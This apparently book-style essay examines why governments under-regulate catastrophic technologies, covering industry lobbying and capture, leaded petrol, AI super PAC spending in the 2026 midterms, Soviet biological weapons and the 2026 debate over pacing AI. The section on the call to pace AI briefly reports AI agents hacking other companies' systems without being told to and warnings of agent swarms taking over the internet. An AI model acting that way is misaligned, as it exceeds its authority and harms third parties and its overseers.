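Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $200 million each and save 300 million people $20 each. The public would gain $6 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion. But a company with $200 million at stake will readily pay $10 million for lawyers and lobbyists, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon reading a bill to save $20. Olson drew this contrast between small and large groups. The five companies can easily agree to share the cost of a campaign, whereas most of the 300 million people free ride on the few who take part.

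In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and governments run it mainly for the industries' benefit. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can supply both in return for subsidies or protection from new competitors. One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not approved any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

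Stigler's theory has trouble with laws that industries fought and lost. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), made room for them by asking who pays for a policy and who benefits:

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs are spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight (labour law) | Client politics: the beneficiaries usually win quietly (protection for airlines) |
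| **Benefits are spread widely** | Entrepreneurial politics: the law needs a champion (car safety) | Majoritarian politics: broad opinion decides (old-age pensions) |

A safety rule for a catastrophic technology usually resembles car safety law politically, in that it is hard to pass but not impossible. Ralph Nader published an attack on unsafe American cars in 1965, General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, and the scandal helped Congress pass a car safety law in 1966. A law that shields an industry from safety rules politically resembles airline regulation instead.

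Catastrophe differs from the $20 example in that each person's stake is large. American regulators value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so by their reckoning avoiding a 1-in-1,000 risk of dying is worth over $10,000. People who believed in the risk would have plenty of reason to care, though they could still free ride.

### Lobbying, capture and shared beliefs

Lobbying, which means trying to persuade lawmakers or officials, is legal and often useful. For example, a legislator who wants to regulate virus research needs to know which experiments a bill would stop, and the laboratories are best able to explain this.

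Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or law is steered towards the interests of the industry it governs. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry tried to cause this shift and plausibly succeeded. Most accusations of capture omit at least one of these steps.

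Officials can also share an industry's view without payment or pressure. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, in which regulators adopt the outlook of people they admire, resemble or often meet. David Sacks, who warned as AI czar against hobbling the United States with regulation, was a venture capitalist before joining the government, and he probably believed what he said. A ban on moving to industry jobs might deter officials who hope to trade favours for a salary, but it does nothing about those who sincerely think the danger is exaggerated. Governments need their own experts to address that problem.

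Industries sometimes create these shared beliefs deliberately, by controlling the research that officials rely on.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921, Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from knocking. Alcohol also worked, but it took much larger quantities and General Motors could not patent it. In 1924, the company and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the lead additive.

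Doctors had long known that lead was a poison. In October 1924, five workers died and dozens fell ill, some of them hallucinating, at a Standard Oil plant that made the lead additive for petrol. New York City and several other places banned the additive. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in 1925 that the poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

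The surgeon general held a conference that May, and Ethyl suspended sales. An expert committee examined 252 men in Ohio and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that wider use and longer exposure might reveal damage that develops slowly, and it wanted the government to keep investigating. Sales resumed, and the government left most of the investigating to the industry.

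For about four decades, the leading authority on the subject was Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, who ran a university laboratory in Cincinnati that the companies paid for. He argued that everyone naturally carries some lead, that the body gets rid of it, and that it does no harm below a threshold. He also thought that critics should have to prove harm before the government acted, although his sponsors funded most of the research that could have proved it. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount, which meant that most of the lead Kehoe considered normal came from pollution.

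The United States began to remove lead from petrol in the 1970s, partly for health reasons and partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers needed to meet the limits in the Clean Air Act of 1970. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now wanted unleaded petrol at every filling station. Ethyl fought the health rules in court and lost in 1976. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

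Fear of a foreign rival played little part in the lead case, so it is good evidence that private gain alone can delay regulation for decades. The case also suggests that a harmful product is easier to remove once another rich industry wants it gone. But it is a weaker guide to catastrophic technologies, because lead harmed people gradually and its sellers did not have to fear sudden ruin. Historians also study the case because it went so badly, and they have less reason to write about industry-funded research that turned out to be right.

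### An estimate of what lobbying changed

In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019), the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure how much lobbying affected the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The bill narrowly passed the House of Representatives in June 2009 and died in the Senate the next year. Companies and other groups spent more than $700 million lobbying on it.

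The effect of lobbying is hard to measure because companies on both sides lobbied, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't. Meng and Rode used a prediction market, where people bet on whether a cap would become law, and looked at how each listed company's share price moved when the odds changed. If a company's shares fell as the bill became more likely to pass, the company was expected to lose from it, and the size of the fall indicated how much. They then compared these figures with companies' lobbying reports and found that companies with more to gain or lose spent more on lobbying.

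Their model of a lobbying contest, based on the pattern of spending, implied that expected losers got more for their money than expected winners, and that lobbying overall cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 percent. They estimated that this 13-point drop added about $60 billion in expected climate damage.

The study's firmest finding is the link between what companies stood to lose and what they spent on lobbying. The 13-point estimate depends on how the study models lobbying, and a different model could give a different number. Meng and Rode estimate that even without any lobbying, the bill would have had only a slightly better than even chance of passing. Their estimate supports Aklin and Mildenberger's view that domestic fights can block climate policy whatever other countries do.

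### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors became major political donors in the United States in 2025 and 2026. They gave mostly to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's donations to super PACs and political nonprofits at over $180 million. The AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to the writer Molly White's tracker, cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

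Two networks dominated, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave $20 million to a nonprofit tied to the network. The company did not allow its gift to be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). That limit may matter less than it appears, because such a gift can free up other money for campaigning.

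By late June, "pro-safety" committees, which favour regulation, had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by "pro-innovation" committees, according to figures from the news site Transformer cited in Fortune (2026). More than $20 million of the total went on one contest, the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

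After that, the networks grew cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge calculated. The results in November were poor for both:

| Race | What the network did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an allied group backed Darline Graham ($4.8 million) | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future backed Aaron Flint ($590,000) | Lost |
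| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future backed Laurie Buckhout in her primary ($509,000) | Lost in November |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future backed Jared Moskowitz ($260,000) | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First backed Scott Singer ($857,000) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First backed Rhett Marques in his primary ($960,000) | Lost in November |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First opposed Gabe Evans ($600,000) | Evans lost |
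| Nebraska, Senate | Public First backed Pete Ricketts ($274,000) | Won |

The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, though White puts the South Carolina spending lower, at nearly $4.1 million. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

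In Wilson's terms, data centres took AI out of client politics because particular towns stood to lose things such as cheap electricity and water, and people there organised. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. But someone who votes against a data centre because of the electricity bill isn't necessarily voting for rules against catastrophe, and politicians could satisfy that voter by having it built elsewhere.

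### State laws and federal pre-emption

Leading the Future most wanted pre-emption, a federal law that overrides state ones. Several states had begun to regulate the most powerful AI models. California passed a law in 2025 that makes large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. New York followed with the law that Bores co-wrote, and Illinois passed a bill in 2026. The industry argues that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an edge (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Greed and fear of rivals are both reasons to support pre-emption, so it is hard to tell which one motivates the industry.

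Two attempts in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws failed in 2025. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes the other attempt, in November. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he cannot repeal them himself. Biometric Update reports that his administration has also urged Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

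In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan offered a compromise, the draft Great American AI Act, which combined federal rules on catastrophic risk with a three-year ban on state regulation of how companies develop models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it. LawAI, a legal research institute, called it the best federal attempt so far but wanted it to override fewer state laws and give the federal government stronger powers. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced a more targeted bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require transparency and independent assessments from developers that spend heavily on AI research.

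Companies opposed the June draft even though it would have replaced a patchwork of state laws with a single national rulebook. This suggests that some of them wanted weaker rules as well as fewer, though they may have had other complaints about such a broad bill.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of advanced AI, and the state laws remained in force. The Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January. Chris Van Hollen, who is running for Senate majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the harm their products cause (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Senator John Hickenlooper asked the candidates for majority leader to consider a ban on AI systems that improve themselves, in a letter released by his office (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). But Democrats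 expect at most 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes there and then Trump's signature. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

### Why spending is poor evidence of influence

Wins and losses among AI-backed candidates don't reliably show whether the money made a difference, because donors choose whom to support. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Its overall win rate mainly reflects how often it backed favourites.

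A donor's losses are also hard to interpret. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races lost, but 2026 was a bad year for Republicans generally. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, thinks Graham received so much because the industry was desperate to keep its allies. If so, she received the money because she was already vulnerable.

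Members of Congress who receive an industry's money often vote its way, but this doesn't show that donations change votes, because the industry gives to people who already agree with it. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies in 2003 and found that roughly three-quarters of the results showed no significant effect of donations on votes, or an effect opposite to the one expected.

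Donations seem to buy access to legislators. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings between its members and the legislator. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior policymakers were three to four times more likely to attend when the office was told to expect donors. Because the offices were assigned at random, donors' existing friendships can't explain the difference. The experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed any policy.

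Political money may also have its largest effect as a threat, before anyone spends it. A state legislator who watched Leading the Future put $8 million into defeating Bores might drop an AI bill, and that effect would not appear in any election result. The network still had just over $20 million when the campaign ended. To detect this influence, researchers would have to compare bills that sponsors withdrew or weakened after a threat with similar bills in places where nobody made one.

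### Bootleggers and Baptists

The opposite worry is that leading companies want regulation because it keeps out competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the standard account in 1983, using the example of laws that ban alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained from them because legal sellers had to close for the day. Politicians could publicly cite the Baptists' moral arguments while also pleasing the bootleggers.

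Andreessen applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to AI in 2023. He called people who sincerely fear AI the Baptists, and executives who would profit from barriers to competition the bootleggers. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Critics of pacing made a similar complaint in 2026, arguing that if every company has to slow down, those already ahead will stay ahead.

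Rules can favor large companies over small ones. A small company needs much the same legal advice as a large one but has less revenue to pay for it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share even though they had not asked for the law. The overall effect faded by the end of the year, though it lasted among advertising suppliers.

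One clue to a rule's purpose is who has to obey it. Stigler would expect a firm that seeks to profit from regulation to ask for barriers to entry, such as a licence that every newcomer needs. Altman came fairly close to this in 2023, when he proposed to the Senate that an agency license AI systems above a certain level of capability. By contrast, the main duties in California's law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act also exempts "smaller innovators", as Representative Obernolte's office called them in a statement. Such exemptions make it hard to use a rule against start-ups, though a start-up loses the exemption just as it becomes a serious competitor.

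A company's support for a rule is more convincing if the rule would delay its own next model or let outside inspectors into its laboratories. A company that backs only rules it already follows gives up nothing and may burden a rival that works differently.

OpenAI's president has funded a network that opposes safety rules, and would have little reason to do so if those rules protected the leading AI companies as a group. The donations are therefore evidence against the claim that they do. The rules could still help Anthropic against OpenAI. WYSU (2026) describes the two companies as rivals for funding, staff and customers as well as opponents on regulation.

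Share prices are another way to test whether investors think strict rules would protect the incumbents. If they do, the incumbents' shares should rise when such rules become more likely. Technology shares, including Nvidia's and Alphabet's, fell in the days after the midterms, losing $2.5 trillion in total, according to Smith. This is weak evidence against this view, since a Democratic Congress might also restrict data centres or raise taxes, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was yet on the stock market. With a prediction market on a particular safety bill, Meng and Rode's method could provide better evidence by showing which companies investors expected to gain.

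None of these tests shows whether a rule is a good one. DuPont stood to profit from substitutes when it began to support limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, and the limits still protected the ozone layer. Fudenberg and Koh's model can't show whether pacing would protect incumbents, because it has no third company waiting to enter the market. If pacing kept such a company out, the two incumbents might want pacing even if there were no danger.

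## Aggression: the pursuit of dominance

Aggression is the wish to dominate others. A state may want superiority for its own sake or for coercion, which means getting its way by threats. Aggression is easily confused with fear, because both lead states to arm and governments describe nearly all their weapons as defensive.

One way to distinguish fear from the pursuit of dominance is to ask whether a state would stop building a weapon if its rival verifiably stopped. A state motivated only by fear would then have little use for the weapon, but one that wants to dominate would have a strong reason to continue, because it would be the only one with the weapon.

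### Security seekers and gain seekers

Political scientists similarly distinguish states that seek security from states that seek gain. Charles Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) calls the second type "greedy", meaning that they are willing to accept losses or take risks to expand when their safety doesn't require it. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) defines a trustworthy state as one that would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it. So security seekers have the preferences of an assurance game, while gain seekers have those of a prisoner's dilemma.

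Mistaking one type for the other is harmful. Threats may deter a gain seeker, but they frighten a security seeker into arming. Concessions reassure a security seeker but tempt a gain seeker to ask for more.

An arms build-up is weak evidence of which type a rival is. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be a gain seeker or a security seeker. It expects a gain seeker to arm for certain, and a security seeker to arm 80 percent of the time because the world is dangerous. When it sees the rival arm, it should raise its estimate that the rival seeks gain only from 50 to 56 percent. Peaceful statements are even weaker evidence, since a gain seeker would make them too.

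Kydd answers that a security seeker can make a concession that a gain seeker would give up too much by making. If half of security seekers but only one in twenty gain seekers would make a certain deep cut in their forces, seeing the cut should lower the estimated chance that a state is a gain seeker from 50 to 9 percent. His main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. But the Soviet Union was running a huge secret biological weapons programme at the time, so even a major concession may reveal only part of what a state is doing.

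The test also has a weakness, which the two-state race shows. Here are three states in that race, with C at 150. W is again the gain from racing alone, L the loss from falling behind and pC the expected loss from a disaster:

| State | W | L | p | pC | If the rival races | If the rival stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears its rival | 10 | 20 | 10% | 15 | Races | Stops |
| Wants to dominate | 40 | 20 | 10% | 15 | Races | Races |
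| Doubts the danger | 10 | 20 | 1% | 1.5 | Races | Races |

The last two states behave identically, although one wants the same things as the fearful state and differs only in its estimate of the risk. So a state that would stop is probably moved by fear, but a state that wouldn't stop is not necessarily aggressive. It may doubt the danger, expect its rival to start again, or have a weapons industry it can't easily shut down.

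### The United States gives up biological weapons

Biological weapons provided something close to the test, because one side did stop. The United States had worked on them since World War II, but on 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that it would give them up, destroy its stocks and restrict its research to defence. A few months later, he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things make. He didn't make any of this conditional on what the Soviet Union did.

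Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. They take days to work, depend on the weather and may infect the side that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said that if anyone used germs against Americans, "we'll nuke 'em". The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued to officials that biological weapons were cheap, so by developing them the United States would show poorer countries how to threaten it.

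This last argument is awkward for premise 4, which says that decision-makers' motives favour development. Here the wish to stay dominant was a reason for restraint, because a country that already has the world's strongest armed forces doesn't want a cheap way to kill millions to become widely available.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins for anything but peaceful purposes. It has no inspectors, but a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials doubted that inspection could work, since a vaccine plant looks much like a weapons plant, and the United States had already given up its own biological weapons anyway.

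### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s, its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that hid weapons work behind research on drugs and vaccines. By some estimates, the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height in the 1980s. Its scientists tried to make antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head before he emigrated to the United States, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the army also kept tons of smallpox virus.

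In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat. Western intelligence agencies had suspected for years that the Soviet Union was cheating, but they learned how much only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

Perhaps Moscow wanted an advantage. It expanded its programme just after its main rival had given up the same weapons, as the test predicts of a state that wants to dominate. The choice of smallpox also fits this explanation, because the virus became a much better weapon once the rest of the world had eradicated the disease and stopped vaccinating. But a secret weapon is no use for coercion, because a state can't give in to a threat it doesn't know about. The weapon could still have been useful in a war, though Milton Leitenberg and Raymond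 Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), found little sign of a settled plan for using it.

Another possibility is that Soviet officials thought the Americans were cheating. Alibek says that he and his colleagues didn't believe Nixon and assumed that the American programme had continued in secret. The United States may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false hints of a secret American programme. With no inspectors, nobody could show the Soviets that they were wrong. But Soviet leaders consistently resisted inspection, which they should have wanted if fear of American germs had been their main motive.

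Finally, the programme may have grown because it suited the people who ran it. Official hostility to genetics under Stalin had left Soviet biology far behind the West's. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded the leadership that the new molecular biology had military uses. The resulting weapons money paid for laboratories that his field would have struggled to get otherwise. The army's biological warfare branch also had a budget and careers to protect.

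In December 1991, Alibek joined a Soviet team that visited former American weapons sites. He found disused and converted buildings, and concluded that the Americans had stopped their offensive work. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report saying that they hadn't. Fear is therefore unlikely to have been the main motive by then. The request looks most like an organisation protecting itself, though one man's memoir is weak evidence, and the Soviet Union was collapsing that month. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work in 1992, but Russia never let foreign inspectors into its main military laboratories.

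Bureaucratic interest seems to best explain the programme's size and long life. The belief that the Americans were cheating probably made the work easier to justify, and the wish for a military advantage influenced which weapons the scientists made. From outside, the Soviet Union looks as if it was seeking gains, but it is not clear that anyone in charge had a definite plan to gain anything.

### The call to pace AI

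In the autumn of 2026, the American government had to decide whether to slow down a technology in which it thought it led. AI agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic had recently hacked into other companies' systems without being told to. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace its development of AI. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) recounts his warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Amodei wanted companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, and governments to negotiate with China. *Agreements that change rivals' incentives* sets out the steps of his plan.

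Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, thought the risks were overblown.

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. ABC30's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he said there could be guardrails, but that "negative forces" were warning about "things that won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". Over the following days he called the danger a hoax and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, by then co-chair of a White House advisory council, told the companies that if they were afraid of superintelligence, they could simply agree not to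 build it.

Trump's question better supports the other side. A warning, like Kydd's expensive gestures, is more believable when it could cost the person giving it a lot of money. Sacks saw this and argued that the warning wasn't so costly. He repeated his charge of regulatory capture and added, Garekar reports, that a slowdown would protect the companies from being sued over a disastrous cyberattack.

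### The accord and the talks with China

Trump chose to let the companies regulate themselves. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The companies also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking others (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). No law enforces the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

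The accord doesn't commit anyone to slow down, so a company that worries about its rivals' speed still has the same reason to hurry. But outside evaluators might tell it sooner what those rivals are doing.

The talks with China were similarly modest. Before Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). After the summit, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents the channel was for or what each side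 would have to report.

The dialogue's name is confusing because Trump had ordered his government to call all AI "super intelligence", or SI. When he or his officials talk about SI, they usually mean AI in general.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both favoured "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could stifle AI. His government had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips three days earlier.

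On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

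### What China says

China's statements don't match Trump's description of its position. At the September summit, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to manage AI and keep it "always under human control" (quoted in ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). In Shenzhen, he called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks, according to the Chinese foreign ministry (summarised in EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In July, he had asked for shared rules and technical standards.

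None of these statements offers to slow China's own development, and the ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. By Kydd's reasoning, Xi's words also reveal little about China's intentions, because a country that is behind and can't buy the best chips benefits if the leading country agrees to limits, whether or not it cares about safety. The United States could have learned more from China's answer, whether yes or no, if it had proposed something that required a real concession from China, such as inspections of data centres in both countries.

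### Dominance, fear or disbelief

Trump's words suggest that he would fail the test, because he wants to keep the American lead in AI whatever China might offer in exchange. On 26 September, he said he would rather not work with China on AI because the United States was ahead, and "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that three days later, he said governing AI with Xi would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors.

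Fear of China explains this less well. A frightened country should be more willing to slow down when it has a large lead, since it could lose some ground and still be ahead. Trump said that America was leading "by a lot", but cited the lead as a reason not to slow down at all. Still, a frightened leader might think that even a large lead could vanish quickly, and Amodei himself warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Other officials sound more fearful than Trump. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted in September that AI needed safety measures so that it "doesn't run away", but said that losing the American edge would threaten national security.

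Disbelief explains Trump's refusal at least as well as the wish to dominate does. If he really thinks the danger is a hoax, he is like the last state in the table, and in his view slowing down would give up a valuable lead for nothing. An opinion piece in The Western Journal similarly argues that neither the White House nor China's Politburo really believes in superintelligence.

Trump's government has acted against AI companies when it believed the danger was real. In June 2026, it banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. It used export controls because it had no AI safety law to rely on. An administration that cared only about staying ahead would be unlikely to have taken the country's best models off the market. The agreement on military decisions also fits this pattern, since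 officials can easily imagine a machine starting a war by mistake.

### The objection from disbelief

Explaining a failure to regulate by fear, greed or aggression may mean blaming motives for what is really a disagreement about facts. Suppose an official has no rivals, shares or election to win, and cares only about human welfare. A new technology would bring the world benefits worth 10, and a catastrophe would do harm worth 150. If she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the expected harm is 15, so she bans the technology. If she thinks it is 2 percent, the expected harm is 3, so she allows it. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent will see her decision to allow it as reckless and look for a selfish motive.

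Such disagreement is common among people who have thought hard about AI, including the researchers in the survey that Roussel and colleagues cite. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy and that people can control it by fairly ordinary means. They don't run an AI company, and greed or a wish to dominate China is an unlikely explanation for their view.

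One reply is that people's motives can lead them to disbelieve warnings. Robert Kehoe may have sincerely thought that the lead in Americans' blood was harmless, but the companies that sold it paid for his laboratory. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. Trump has also made American leadership in AI central to his legacy, which gives him a reason to find the warnings implausible. This reply is reasonable but easy to abuse, because anyone can dismiss an opponent's opinion by pointing to something the opponent gains from it, as Sacks did with Amodei.

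A fairer approach is to see whether someone's belief changes when only the evidence changes, or when only their interests do. If Trump called AI dangerous only when the company responsible was Chinese, this would suggest his interests were shaping his beliefs. The ban on Anthropic's models counts against that, although he had been feuding with the company. His move from "hoax" in September to "minimum guardrails" in November is harder to interpret. By then, his party had lost an election in which AI was a major issue, so he may have changed his language without changing his mind.

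Disbelief explains the other cases much less well. After Hiroshima, both superpowers knew what an atomic bomb could do, and they still failed to agree on controlling it. Soviet scientists who worked with plague and smallpox knew that these diseases were deadly, and after Sverdlovsk their superiors knew that germs could escape. The heads of AI companies can't claim disbelief either. Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while the company sought a valuation of more than $2 trillion. People who accept the danger and build the technology anyway must be motivated by rivalry, private gain, or the hope that they will be more careful than whoever would replace them.

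So the objection weakens the argument's explanation of why governments regulate too little more than its prediction that they will. A government that doesn't believe in a danger will regulate it too little, just as an aggressive one will, but the remedies are different. Inspection can reassure a government that fears its rival, and sanctions might deter one that wants to dominate. Neither will persuade a government to join an agreement against something it considers imaginary. That takes evidence from people it trusts, and even good evidence may not be enough. In a September poll cited by KSL, 55 percent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and Trump had heard about the same hacks and warnings as they had.

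## Short political horizons and neglect of rare disasters

Officials may leave the public unprotected even if they fear no rival, own no shares in the industry and accept every warning, because protection must be paid for before the next election and most of the benefit comes after it. This is political short-termism, the preference of voters or officials for early benefits over larger later ones. A different problem arises when hardly anyone feels the danger because nothing like it has happened before. A longer term of office might encourage a mayor to repair a dam known to be weak, but it would not help if the mayor had never thought about the dam.

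### Protection that pays off after the election

Suppose a country can spend 1 on protection against a disaster that would cost 20 and has a 1 percent chance of striking each year until it happens. Over a four-year term, the chance of disaster is about 4 percent, so the protection saves an expected 0.8, which is less than it costs. Over fifty years, the chance is about 39 percent and the expected saving is 7.9. The expected saving matches the cost after a little over five years, so an official who considers only the four-year term would conclude that the protection isn't worth buying.

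Ordinary discounting doesn't justify the refusal, because the protection is still worth about 3.2 over fifty years if the country discounts future savings at 5 percent a year. People also don't have to care about future generations to want it. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the politician and economist Andrew Leigh, cites calculations by the economist Charles Jones on the existential risk from AI. In some versions, spending 1 percent of national income each year to reduce the risk is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. In Jones's main version, the figure is above 8 percent.

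Short terms matter much less when the danger is close. If the annual chance of disaster were 10 percent, the protection would save an expected 6.9 within one term, and even a selfish official would fund it. So short terms help explain why governments did little about advanced AI in the 2010s, when most people thought any danger was decades away. They are a weaker excuse for an official in 2026 who believes Amodei's warning about the next twelve months. But many of AI's benefits, such as investment and rising share prices, also arrive before the next election.

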